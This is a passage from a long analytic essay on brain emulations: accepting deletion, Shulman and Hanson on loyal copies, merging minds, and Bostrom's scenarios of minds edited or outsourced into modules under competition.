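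None of these studies asked about deletion. A teletransporter passenger expects someone to step out who remembers stepping in, but a copy deleted at the end of her hour has no such successor. The next copy starts from the same saved state, so she is something like a sister, and Shulman concedes that the survey question doesn't cover "copy-siblings". The experiments on duplicates don't show whether people would accept deletion either. Someone who thinks Derek is on both Venus and Mars might not mind if the Derek on Mars vanished, or might think that Derek had lost half his life. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, describe the public as understudied on this subject, and the studies above support that.

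### How selection could change the prevailing belief

If scanning destroys the brain, the volunteers will come largely from the 27.5 per cent, or from members of the public who share their view, along with some people who are dying anyway. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 per cent of respondents said that they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, found the least moral approval of uploading among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. So an emulation society would probably begin with unusual views about survival, even before any competition for jobs. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) similarly argues that the first people to become emulations would bring their values with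 them and "set the tone" for everyone else.

Competition for hardware then selects further for emulations that accept deletion. Suppose that every emulation pays for her computer out of her wages, and that those who accept deletion produce 2.5 times as much per hour of computing as those who refuse. The accepters can outbid the refusers for hardware, and they bid against each other until rent takes nearly everything they earn. A refuser on the same machine then earns 40 per cent of her rent. Even if the accepters' advantage were only 5 per cent, her wages would fall about 5 per cent short of the rent every month. She would have to give up her computer unless she could live off savings for a while or find work that a short-lived copy does badly.

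If the society began with 36 accepters for every 64 refusers, almost everyone in it could accept deletion some time later without anyone having changed their mind. Views can shift in a similar but milder way today. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers who took both surveys had mostly kept their opinions, and that much of the change in departments seemed to come from younger staff with different views.

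A law against routine deletion would depend on voters who think that deletion kills someone. Without the law, if emulations can vote, the market gradually replaces those voters with others who see nothing wrong with deletion. If an effective law comes first, this selection never starts and the original belief can persist, so the timing of the law could decide which belief a society ends up with. Biological humans who kept all the votes could hold on to their view for longer, but they would be governing workers who found it old-fashioned. Shulman also expects economic and military competition between countries to undermine national bans.

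The new population's testimony wouldn't help anyone decide who was right, just as the contentment of Hanson's low-paid copies proves little about low pay. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about survival by uploading would, by definition, stay enthusiastic. Likewise, a faithful emulation of someone who accepts deletion would still accept it.

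Whether the workers are mistaken depends on what personal identity is. Woike and colleagues quote the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that each person's own weighting of body, memory and so on helps determine her actual identity, not merely her opinion of it. If so, selection might produce people who really do survive things that would have killed their ancestors. Nozick's view probably doesn't extend to deletion, because the next copy inherits nothing from the deleted one. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that a mind could survive uploading only if it were an abstract object, like a novel, which can have many copies. Deleting one copy would then be like burning one copy of the novel. But Goldwater adds that the leading theories of personal identity treat minds as particular concrete things. If those theories are right, selection would fill the world with people who wrongly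 believe they survive deletion. *Replication Ethics* (2017) leaves open whether identity amounts to anything more than psychological continuity, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle the question.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He separated the general claim that evolution favours large groups with shared values from the specific claim that emulations could share values unusually easily, and he rejected most of both.

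On the general claim, he pointed out that values are well integrated within one brain or a small team, but much less so across a species or a nation. If sharing values were easy and very useful, large organisations would do more of it. He suspected Shulman of picturing values as a small file that a designer can install in every part of a large system without extra effort. In a real mind, values may be closely connected to everything else, and they may diverge as the mind's parts adapt to different circumstances. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of work. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination, because people who want the same thing can still get in each other's way. A commenter under the post added that it also matters what the values are. If every copy wants above all to stay alive herself, the copies share a value but will still fight over the last computer.

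He objected that resetting throws away learning. Suppose one copy spends a year on leases and another a year on divorces. There may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind, so a lineage that always restarts from a single template has to pick a generalist who is worse in each field than the specialist. He was also sceptical of engineering minds for loyalty. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

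Finally, Hanson argued that property, contracts and trade could capture most of the gains without any devotion to a group. Farmers have long faced starvation when their land yielded too little, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and that her life will end when she can no longer pay for it. Hanson granted that this would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but thought it would require much less selection than loyalty to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings within a lineage would add little cost.

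In a later addition to the post, he conceded that the workers in one range of tasks might all be copies of a single intensively trained emulation, and that they would coordinate somewhat more easily. He saw no reason for this easier coordination to extend to larger scales.

### Which advantages survive the reply

The gain from rested copies holds up best. Hanson relies on it himself when he predicts that spurs will do most of the work, and he disputes only whether it requires a superorganism. But his contracts look weaker here than he suggests. Wages are of little use to a copy with an hour to live. An employer could pay her lineage instead, but that motivates her only if she cares about her lineage. The employer could also promise to extend her life if she works well, but that uses up the computing time that deletion was meant to save. Whoever controls the hardware can switch it off to make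 her stop on time, but can't easily make her try hard. So even in a world that runs on contracts, employers would have good reason to prefer copies who don't mind being deleted, though those copies wouldn't need to be willing to die for a cause.

Mass experiments on training also remain possible, at roughly the scale Hanson concedes. A lineage that sells lease drafting can run 1,000 training trials, each on a copy of its best drafter, and use the winner as the new template. Hanson's point about specialists limits how many trades one template can serve, but it does not reduce the gain within a trade. Experimenters could instead recruit paid volunteers who keep running afterwards, but this would cost much more because someone would have to pay to run the 999 who didn't win.

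A lineage can keep its values only partly stable if it also wants to use what its members learn. Hanson is right that a single template wastes learning. In the earlier example, an ordinary worker who sleeps and gets tired produces 0.4 units an hour, so if a year's experience triples her output, she reaches 1.2 and beats a fresh generalist at 1.0. But Shulman allows for new saves after learning, so the lineage could save the lease specialist after her year and run rested copies of her at 3.0. Her values have had a year to drift, however, so the examiners must test her again. A lineage with ten specialists could probably manage that. One with 100,000, each adapting to a different client, would face something like the waste Hanson describes. Resetting therefore suits large numbers of identical, repetitive jobs, such as guarding a building or answering routine queries, but is a poor fit for research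 or management.

Restraint in copying is the weakest of the four, since courts could enforce a limit that everyone agreed to before copying. But Hanson's point against Hughes, that illegal copies are hard to find, also counts against Hanson here, because a lineage that limits its numbers by contract would have the same trouble finding extra copies made by its own members. Loyalty would be valuable wherever computers are easy to hide, but would add little where the authorities can see what each computer is running.

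## Merging minds to share knowledge and remove conflicts of interest

Hanson's reply to Shulman raised the problem that there may be no way to combine in one mind what two specialised copies have learned. Merging would do that if it worked, and it could also join people who were never copies of each other. Sotala and Valpola describe several degrees of merging. In the lightest, two people keep their own thoughts and sometimes pass information over a direct link, or one receives a copy of the other's memories. In the fullest, they have one set of memories and a single train of thought. In between, they share a memory but think separately. This middle case matters because people with all the same memories can still want different things.

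### Three routes

The most direct way to merge two minds is to wire two living brains together. The model is the corpus callosum, a band of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of a human brain. Sotala and Valpola guess that merging two people would take a similar number of connections, or at least millions.

Current implants are a long way from that. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026). The corpus callosum has about 200,000 times as many fibres, and even a million connections would take about 1,000 implants. An electrode can pick up several neurons at once, but far too few to make up the difference. The N1 also only records, whereas a two-way link has to write to the brain as well. Neuralink's device for writing is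 a visual implant called Blindsight, which the company had not reported putting in a human by November 2026, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026).

The N1 is also slow. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications, says that participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. People talk at about 150 words a minute, so two people with today's implants would communicate faster by talking.

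In 2012, Sotala and Valpola thought the remaining problem was "merely one of scaling up and improving current techniques", and they cited a 96-electrode array described in 2006. If the electrode count rose from 96 in 2006 to 1,024 in January 2024, when Neuralink implanted its first patient, it doubled about every five years. At that rate it would reach a million in the 2070s and 200 million in the 2110s. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* gives much faster targets for Neuralink, with more than 25,000 channels by 2028. If the company hit that target and kept up the pace, it would reach a million in about 2033. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the slower one extrapolates from two data points and the faster one relies on a company's ambitions.

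Sotala and Valpola prefer a second route, using an artificial extension of the cortex that a person carries around, which they call an exocortex. The device would connect to the brain and learn as the cortex does. Over months or years, the brain and the device would learn to interpret each other's signals, and memories would gradually spread into the device. Two people could then connect their devices. If manufacturers agreed on a standard interface, even strangers could connect on first meeting.

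The proposal relies on a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area of the cortex has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from neighbouring areas help determine which one prevails. Because the areas keep influencing each other, most of the cortex ends up representing the same object at the same time. A device with enough connections could take part in this process, sometimes influencing the cortex's interpretation and sometimes adopting it.

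Some experiments support the idea that the cortex can use unfamiliar input. When surgeons rerouted visual fibres to the hearing area of young animals, that area developed visual representations. Adults who wear a display on the tongue start to perceive its tickling as sight. In a 2010 experiment, rats with electrodes in two brain areas learned to control the output of one using feedback that researchers sent to the other. An exocortex would have to do more than this, such as letting one person remember what another saw. Sotala and Valpola also assume that most of the cortex runs variations of one algorithm, and acknowledge that neuroscientists have debated this.

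The third route is to emulate both brains first and join them in software. If Albert and Bob run on the same computer, a programmer can connect a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's as easily as she can connect two of Albert's, but she has to know which neurons to connect. Albert's memory of his grandmother is a pattern spread over his own synapses, and the same pattern would mean nothing in Bob's brain. Copies of one person should be easier to join because they start with identical wiring. Experimenters could also try thousands of connections on copies who accept being deleted.

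Even then, adding one mind's knowledge to another may not be simple. A comment on *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* makes this point about instances of the AI model Claude, which are already exact copies of each other. Pasting text from one instance to another works until the receiving instance's context window is full, and training the new knowledge into a model may damage its existing knowledge. An emulated brain might have similar trouble if several trains of thought kept changing the same synapses.

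### What real brains show

Sotala and Valpola describe merging as a split-brain operation in reverse. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy in some patients by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half then seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and control of movement, and Sotala and Valpola infer that there are now two conscious minds. They reason that if cutting the fibres turns one mind into two, adding fibres between two people should combine their minds into one.

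Researchers disagree about the first part of this argument, partly because each patient behaves like one person in most of daily life. The second part is weaker, because the two halves of a brain develop together and adapt to each other's signals from before birth, while Albert's and Bob's brains have developed separately for decades. The operation shows that communication between the halves depends on these fibres, but not that 200 million new fibres would give two adults a common memory.

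The Hogan twins, whose brains are joined by a bridge of tissue, are better evidence that a link between two people can carry experiences. But their bridge also formed before birth, and they are still two people. Sebo classes them as networked minds, which are separate but directly connected, rather than combined minds, whose parts include some of the very same mental states. So a permanent link may let two people know a great deal about each other without ever making them one person. That would still be useful, but it would do less to remove conflicts of interest.

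### Shared knowledge and several trains of thought

Merging could let one mind notice connections between facts that different people now know separately. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist who merges with a physicist. A pattern in economics might resemble one in physics, but only someone with deep knowledge of both would see it. In conversation, the physicist could explain the physics pattern only if one of them already suspected that it was relevant.

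Merging the minds of two experts in different subjects would probably help them combine their knowledge, but the gain is easy to exaggerate. The merged mind would have all their ideas in one memory but would still have to notice which pairs are useful. If each expert knows 10,000 useful ideas, there are 100 million pairs, and checking one every second would take over three years. The closest thing today is a person with degrees in both subjects. Such people do make discoveries that others miss, but they don't make everyone else obsolete. Merging would save years of study and would work for combinations of subjects that no one person has time to learn.

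Another gain would be the ability to attend to several things at once. In a well-known experiment, people watching a basketball game failed to notice a man in a gorilla suit walking through it. A mind with two trains of thought could follow the ball with one and notice the gorilla with the other. Sotala and Valpola doubt that a biological brain can do this, because active neurons suppress their neighbours and the two trains of thought would interfere with each other. An exocortex might keep the two trains of thought separate while letting both update the same memory.

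Two ordinary copies can also do two things at once, but merging would let each remember the other's work. In the earlier example, a copy lost a third of her output because she spent 20 minutes of every hour catching up, and shared memory could recover that output. The advantage would be large in projects where everyone's work depends on everyone else's, and close to zero when 60 copies draft 60 independent clauses.

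### Free-riding, contracts and the size of firms

Merging could also stop people from leaving the work to others. Suppose ten engineers maintain a program that they all use. An engineer who contributes a unit of effort loses 1, but every member of the group, including her, gains 0.3, for a total benefit of 3. Her own net loss is 0.7. If all ten contribute a unit, each gains 2 overall, but an engineer who does nothing while the other nine contribute gains 2.7. If they are all self-interested, nobody contributes and nobody gains anything.

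A merged mind would have no reason to withhold effort. It would pay 10 and receive 30, a gain of 20, or 2 for each former member. The engineers could instead sign a contract. If monitoring and penalties cost 0.5 per engineer and get the same effort out of everyone, each engineer gains 1.5. Merging is then worse than a contract if the operation and the months of adjustment together cost more than 0.5 per engineer.

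A light link might narrow the gap further. If each engineer can look through the others' memories of the working day, nobody can pretend to have worked. If this cuts the cost of enforcing the contract from 0.5 to 0.1, and the link itself costs very little, the engineers gain 1.9 each while remaining ten separate people, and full merging would add only 0.1. Loyal copies of the kind Shulman described would gain the full 2 without any link, although Hanson doubted that loyalty would be as cheap as this assumes.

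Shared memory alone doesn't remove the motive for free-riding. Sebo gives the example of a man whose daytime self wants to stay sober and whose night-time self wants to drink, even though the two selves share a brain and most of their memories. Ten engineers who shared one memory but had different wishes could have the same problem, so the figure of 2 applies only if merging also gives them common aims.

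Economists have long compared these alternatives for companies. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all, when people could buy everything they need from each other. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because people have to find out prices and negotiate contracts, whereas a manager inside a firm can tell someone what to do. A firm therefore grows until doing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it from outside. On this account, whether minds merge depends on how the cost of merging compares with the cost of contracts, and technology could reduce either. Blockworks' *The Coasean Singularity is nigh* says that when websites and email made dealing with outsiders cheaper, companies such as Apple and Nike became organisers of global supply chains. Devices that let minds inspect each other could likewise make it easier to stay separate and trade.

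In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) applied the same comparison to AI systems. Dai points out that two companies that merge avoid bargaining with each other but have more trouble with managers and staff who pursue their own ends. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third one, designed to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and handing everything over to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Nobody can do this with two people today, because a human brain doesn't contain a list of goals that someone could read and average. The two sides would also still have to bargain over the weights.

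Dai later considered what cheap coordination would do to the size of organisations. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, starts from the fact that many industries become more efficient as firms get bigger. Companies still stop growing at some point, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. The engineers can illustrate this. Suppose the 0.5 pays for each of them to watch nine colleagues, which comes to about 0.056 per colleague. If the group grows and a unit of effort still produces 3 in total, full effort is still worth 2 to each member. But in a group of 37, watching 36 colleagues costs 2, and the whole gain has gone. (Real firms hire supervisors instead, which is cheaper, though someone has to watch the supervisors.)

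Dai argues that if every worker were an AI that wanted only what the chief executive wanted, almost all the costs of differing values would disappear, and firms could grow much larger. He thinks a country might put its whole economy under copies of a single AI and outcompete countries that refused.

This is a good argument about shared goals, but it doesn't require shared memories, so it supports loyal copies at least as much as merging. It also ignores the difficulty of moving information. Head office may not know that a shop has run out of umbrellas, however loyal the shopkeeper is. Dwarkesh Patel addresses this in *What fully automated firms will look like*, where he imagines an AI chief executive who sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. Merging human emulations could in principle provide both shared goals and shared knowledge, but only if it merges their aims as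 well as their memories, and nobody has shown that either is possible.

### Errors, saboteurs and incompatible values

A drawback of merging minds is that the members may all make the same mistake. Suppose nine analysts each get a yes-or-no question wrong 30 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. If they merge into one mind with one opinion, their pooled knowledge has to cut that mind's error rate from 30 to 10 per cent to match the vote. Real analysts read the same newspapers and make some of the same errors, so voting helps them less. A merged mind could take a majority vote among several trains of thought, but these would all draw on the same memories, including any false ones.

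Merging also exposes a group to sabotage. Sotala and Valpola suggest that someone could deliberately create a flawed mind, with false information or hidden aims, and send it to join a rival group. If each newcomer has a 1 per cent chance of being a saboteur, a group that accepts 100 of them has about a 63 per cent chance of admitting at least one. A cautious group could first test each newcomer on a separate copy of itself, but it would still have to recognise any damage. Merging puts secrets at risk too, because a person who merges with a friend gives her everything that others have told him in confidence, and anyone who captures her can then get all of it.

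Even honest people may misjudge whether they agree. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds who merge to promote communism and discover, after studying it together, that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They may then want to split up. Merging can also work as a trade between minds with different aims. A mind that wants to protect Finland's economy might join one that wants to protect Sweden's, since it is fairly easy to do both and merging should stop either side from betraying the deal. That last expectation seems too optimistic. *When Two Become One* (2024), a paper on the medical ethics of linking brains, lists psychological domination among the possible harms. If Sweden's defender has the stronger personality, the merged mind might gradually stop caring about Finland, and no separate mind would remain to object.

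These problems are smallest for copies of one person who have only recently separated, because they have nearly the same values, few secrets from each other and the same wiring. But they also have the least to teach each other. The economist and the physicist would gain much more from merging, but they are harder to join and less likely to agree.

### Whether minds ready to merge would take over

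Sotala and Valpola suggest that emulations who don't mind losing their separate identity could come to dominate. If merging makes them more productive, selection would favour them, just as it favours people willing to be copied. A large part of humanity might eventually be indifferent to preserving a personal identity.

Merging by itself reduces the number of minds, since ten people become one. It spreads only if merged minds copy themselves or gather wealth faster than others, so the speed depends on whom they compete with. Suppose gains turn into growth, and merged groups grow by 4 per cent a year, groups with contracts by 3 per cent, and people who can't cooperate not at all, which keeps the engineers' ratio of 2 to 1.5. Merged groups then double in size relative to people who can't cooperate in about 18 years, but take about 72 years to double relative to groups with contracts. Abstainers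 who are good at writing contracts could therefore hold out for a long time, though they would still shrink relative to merged groups.

How far abstainers fall behind also depends on whether minds can share knowledge without sharing values, which Sotala and Valpola leave open. If they can, an abstainer could acquire the physicist's knowledge without otherwise changing, and so get most of the benefit of merging while avoiding most of its dangers. This would resemble the trade in modules that Bostrom discusses. Otherwise, each set of memories she takes in brings some of another person's wishes with it, and after enough of them it may be unclear what she is preserving by refusing to merge.

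Sotala and Valpola take the first possibility to an extreme. Minds might come to share memories as freely as bacteria swap genes, without keeping a fixed identity. Once all minds had nearly the same memories, they would differ only in their ultimate goals. Selection would then favour some goals over others, because a mind that wants only to multiply has more options than one that also wants to protect a particular landmark.

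Copying may also make reluctance to merge easier to overcome. Someone who would never merge herself might let a copy do it, if she only cares that one version of her carries on as before. The merged mind would still gain her skills. Sotala and Valpola note that this won't work for people with a strong instinct for self-preservation, because the copy will have the same instinct and refuse.

Merging need not end with everyone in a single mind. In his 2008 message, Dai thought that minds which can't literally merge might rewrite themselves to share one set of goals, with a trusted third party checking that nobody cheats. The process may stop when only two groups are left, because there is no third party to check them. Beren (2026), in *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards*, assumes a world in which AI minds merge often, and argues that independent agents would become rare at the lower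 level and reappear at a higher one. Competition would then continue between groups, so a person who joined one to escape it would still be competing as part of that group.

People who stayed outside might have less legal protection too. Hanson hoped that very capable machines would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs that can merge their goals don't need laws to settle disputes with each other. The same could be true of merged emulations. However, several rival groups would still need some way to deal with each other, and their rules might happen to protect outsiders.

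### Whether merging is desirable

People may refuse to merge because they think it would kill them. If Albert and Bob merge into "Albob", he remembers being both of them. According to Sotala and Valpola, some versions of the psychological account of personal identity make him both Albert and Bob. Other versions don't allow two earlier people to be the same later person, so Albob might be someone new, and Albert and Bob might no longer exist. On that view, merging someone by force could be murder. The law would also have to decide whether Albob owes Bob's debts. If he didn't, people would merge to escape their creditors.

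In *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm debated the wider question of whether merging minds would be valuable, with little argument about whether it is feasible. Danaher had already co-written a defence of the "hivemind society", in which people give up much of their individuality. Nyholm explicitly set technological worries aside and concentrated on conceptual and moral questions. The debate draws on work about group agency, personal identity, privacy and what makes a life meaningful, including a theory that meaning belongs to individuals. If that theory is right, a merged mind could achieve a great deal without making any of its members' lives more meaningful. A defender of merging can reply that people already find meaning in families and movements larger than themselves, though those people remain individuals.

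The amount of happiness in a merged world is also hard to work out. Sebo tentatively argues that when two connected minds have access to the same pleasure, it should count once. Ten people who share a single experience of a concert might then have one pleasure, rather than the ten they would have if they enjoyed it separately. The connection could also make the experience more intense, however, and Sebo doesn't claim to know whether this would outweigh the reduction in the number of pleasures.

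The debate between Danaher and Nyholm also raises the possibility that merging is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that a person can't rationally evaluate until she has had it. Becoming a parent is an example. People could learn something from a light link or a short trial, but a trial of full merging is useful only if the two minds can separate afterwards. Sotala and Valpola don't know whether merged minds could separate, or whether separation would cause serious damage after a certain point.

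## Editing minds and splitting them into specialised parts

An emulation who refuses to merge with anyone could still edit her own mind to keep up with those who do. She could improve an ability, for example by doubling the number of facts she can think about at once. She could alter a motive, so that she no longer misses her family during working hours. Or she could delete her ability to do arithmetic and buy calculations from a firm. Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that competition might push such changes so far that everything we value about minds would disappear.

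### When an edited mind is still the same person

Improving an ability raises the fewest doubts about identity. If Ann wakes up with a better memory, she still remembers her childhood and wants what she wanted yesterday, so she is the same person on the psychological account. Her better memory may gradually change what she enjoys and whom she likes talking to, as education can.

Altering a motive is a harder case, because character is part of psychological continuity. One small edit leaves nearly all of Ann's character in place, but a thousand could turn her into someone who cares only about work. Because each version overlaps heavily with the one before, the result may still be Ann on the psychological account, just as a woman of sixty is the same person she was at ten. Ann could therefore survive every edit and still become someone she would once have despised.

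In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a "safety pact". Before an edit, Ann gives somebody she trusts the power to reverse it if she would not have approved of the result beforehand. An emulation could appoint an unedited copy of herself. This should catch a single bad edit, but it would protect her less against a long series of edits if each overseer were a copy of the latest version, already used to the earlier changes. Ann could keep the original copy in charge throughout, but she would have to pay for its hardware, and it might veto edits that her job required.

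Buying a service is different again, because a firm then controls part of Ann's thinking. In Chalmers's thought experiment, a surgeon replaces Dave's brain bit by bit with circuits that do what the old tissue did and that only Dave uses. A rented arithmetic module works differently from the tissue it replaces, serves thousands of other customers and stops when Ann stops paying. Few people would say that a man who forgot his times tables had ceased to exist, so Ann can probably lose her arithmetic safely. Her ability to decide what to do is a harder case, as is language, since she does much of her thinking in it. If firms supply all of these, little may be left of Ann except some memories and goals.

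Changing an ability may also change a motive. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, to improve attention, but *Beyond attention* reports that it also made healthy adults less dishonest. Buying better concentration might likewise change some of an emulation's wishes.

### The mindless outsourcers

In Bostrom's first scenario, people become emulations and copy themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate single abilities and connect a module from one mind to modules from others. Two modules may need training before they can exchange anything useful, so modules that follow a common standard are worth more, and standards spread. There could be several standards, with some modules specialising in translating between them. Emulations first rent arithmetic modules to do their accounts. Later they hire a language module to put their thoughts into words, and then an executive module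 that reads their goals and manages their lives. Bostrom compares those who keep doing these things themselves to people who knit their own cardigans, and expects them to be less efficient and lose out over time.

Renting abilities could save the cost of running them while they are idle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mind has 50 abilities, each costing 2 cents an hour to run, and its owner uses each 5 per cent of the time. Running them all constantly costs $1 an hour, while renting them at the same rate only when needed would cost an average of 5 cents an hour. But if engineers can isolate an ability such as arithmetic at all, the owner could probably pause it and keep it in storage, which would save nearly as much. Better quality is a stronger reason to rent. A firm with a million customers who each pay $1 can spend up to $1 million on improving its arithmetic, which none of those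 customers could afford alone.

The result could be a rich and technologically advanced economy with nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom points out that a multinational company is highly complex, but most of us value it only for what it does for people. We also think a surgeon does no wrong by removing a diseased piece of brain if this helps the patient. If a module is no more conscious than that piece of tissue, and a network of modules is no more conscious than a company, then nobody is left whose welfare matters. Bostrom does not object to silicon as such, because a world of conscious machines would still have someone in it to enjoy the wealth.

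Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares this process to an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. The RNA no longer had to produce a protein coat, and strands without the unnecessary instructions copied faster. By Sotala's account, the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations. The comparison shows well how quickly selection can remove what an environment makes unnecessary. But a mind that had given up its abilities would depend on its suppliers, as the short strands depended on Spiegelman to keep supplying the dishes. A cautious mind might therefore keep some spare abilities in case a supplier raised its prices or collapsed.

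### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, minds stay conscious but lose much of what makes life worth living. People enjoy jokes, love, art, sport and parenting for their own sake. A taste for such things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help emulations. The fittest workers might do nothing but repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

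Bostrom attributes today's high average income partly to a temporary mismatch. Evolution didn't prepare people for contraception or sperm banks, so most people have far fewer children than they could, and the economy has grown faster than the population. He expects that if technology and society stopped changing, selection would gradually favour people who wanted as many children as possible. As an early sign, he cites the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman. Emulations could copy themselves almost instantly, so for them the mismatch could end very soon.

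This scenario requires much less technology than outsourcing, because selective copying could produce it without anyone isolating a module. Hanson's emulated workaholics, who love their jobs and have little free time, are a mild version. Bostrom offers both scenarios as reasons to doubt that evolution will continue to produce things we value, but he says there is no strong reason to think that it will or won't go this way by default.

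### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom calls those who remain conscious and keep their hobbies "eudaemonic agents", and he distinguishes two ways others could outcompete them. They might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out, or they might keep everything they have while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero. The abstainers in the earlier growth example lose out in the second way, falling from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent in about 122 years even though their numbers keep rising.

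Bostrom considers even this a disaster, because the rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported far more worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist may find it tolerable. The disagreement resembles the one between Hanson and Hughes over the 20 million copies that a minimum wage would prevent. Bostrom also doubts that the arrangement would stay peaceful. Rivals with nearly all the wealth could seize the rest or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour.

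### Whether the parts would work together

The outsourcing scenario assumes that engineers can standardise modules, that buyers reward efficiency, and that those who keep their own functions lose out as a result. Bostrom raises a serious doubt about the first assumption. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module built to suit it, and both might have to suit the executive module. Fifty abilities form 1,225 pairs, so making them all compatible without a common standard could cost a great deal. In that case, the most efficient unit might be about as large as a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no good reason to be confident of it, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

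Tasks probably differ in how closely the parts of a mind must work together. Long division needs only a question and an answer, so people could hand it to pocket calculators without changing anything else about themselves. Comforting a friend draws on memories of her, a feeling for words and a judgement about what she can bear to hear, within a few seconds. Outsourcing would probably go a long way for calculation and be much less attractive for tasks closer to the executive.

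Buyers also don't always want the cheapest service. A company that needs its accounts checked won't care whether an accountant or a set of modules does it, but someone who wants a friend may insist on a conscious one. That demand could support some whole minds, but not many if most paid work resembled accounting.

### Whether play and consciousness would pay for themselves

Play might survive because it helps people to learn. Children practise skills in games, and adults sometimes find new ideas while playing. But with copying, one mind can do the learning and its copies can do the work. If a lawyer plays for 1,000 hours while she trains, and a million copies of her then work for 1,000 hours each, play takes up about one hour in a million. The copies would remember her play but wouldn't play any more themselves. Play would last longer in jobs where workers have to keep finding new ideas.

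Play might also survive as a signal. Peahens can judge a peacock's fitness from his tail, because a weak bird can't grow a magnificent one, and people may similarly judge each other's minds by wit or music. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. Many such displays exist to attract mates, but emulations reproduce by copying. Auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly, much as lenders now rely on bank statements far more than on a borrower's watch. And some displays are too wasteful to be worth having. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by publicly destroying their own wealth.

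His point about auditing is convincing for skills, and copying strengthens it, because an employer who doubts a lawyer's ability can test a copy of her on a day's work. Friendship is harder to audit, because friends may have to spend a lot of time together to learn whether they will still like each other in ten years.

If general ability required consciousness, selection couldn't remove consciousness from whatever does the general thinking. Nobody knows whether it does, and researchers have no agreed test for consciousness that could settle the question. Even if it does, an economy might need only one conscious manager for every thousand unconscious modules, and that manager wouldn't need to enjoy the work.

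### Reasons for more hope

The danger depends largely on whether minds would lose what matters in one step or in many. Suppose a single edit removes consciousness and everyone can tell when it has happened. People who value consciousness would have little reason to accept the edit for themselves, because they wouldn't be there to enjoy the extra income. They might make unconscious copies to work for them, but this needn't be a problem while the owners stay in control. Gradual loss is more dangerous. If Ann can double her income by giving up a thousandth of what she values, the offer looks good, and so does the next one. She might accept hundreds before noticing how much she has lost. Still, the last few offers would look much more like the single edit, so she would have a selfish reason to refuse them.

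Minds may also be able to keep the capacity for enjoyment with little loss of competitiveness. People may dislike work partly because evolution gave them short time horizons, which suit modern careers badly. An edit that made distant goals feel more rewarding could let someone enjoy her job without losing her sense of humour. If keeping that sense of humour reduced her lineage's growth by 0.1 per cent a month, minds like hers would take about 58 years to halve in number relative to humourless rivals. That would leave time to notice the trend and agree on a rule against it. The rule would be fairly easy to accept because obeying it would slow growth so little. Without a rule, minds like hers would fall to about a thousandth of their initial numbers, relative to those rivals, in under 600 years.

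Leisure is a much bigger competitive disadvantage than enjoyment during work. If a worker takes a fifth of her hours off and her lineage grows 20 per cent less each month as a result, its size relative to its competitors halves in about three months. So there is a fairly good case that future minds could keep the ability to enjoy themselves while they work, and a much weaker one that they would keep long dinners with friends. Bostrom proposes a world authority that could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds.

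### Stimulants as a present-day case

People who take drugs to improve their thinking already modify their minds in a small and temporary way. MacKellar, in *Cyberneuroethics*, distinguishes three kinds of benefit from brain implants, which apply to drugs too. An intrinsic benefit is good in itself, such as being able to remember a happy day. An instrumental benefit helps someone do something, such as solve a problem at work. A positional benefit improves someone's place relative to others, and it disappears when everyone has it.

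Suppose 100 equally able students compete for 10 places, and a pill doubles the odds of whoever takes it. The first user's chance rises from 10 per cent to nearly 20. Once all 100 take the pill, everyone is back at 10 per cent but now bears its cost and side effects. If one student then stops, her chance falls to about 5 per cent. This is a collective-action problem if the pill only affects the ranking. If the students are training as surgeons and the pill also makes them better at operating, patients gain even though no student is more likely to get a place.

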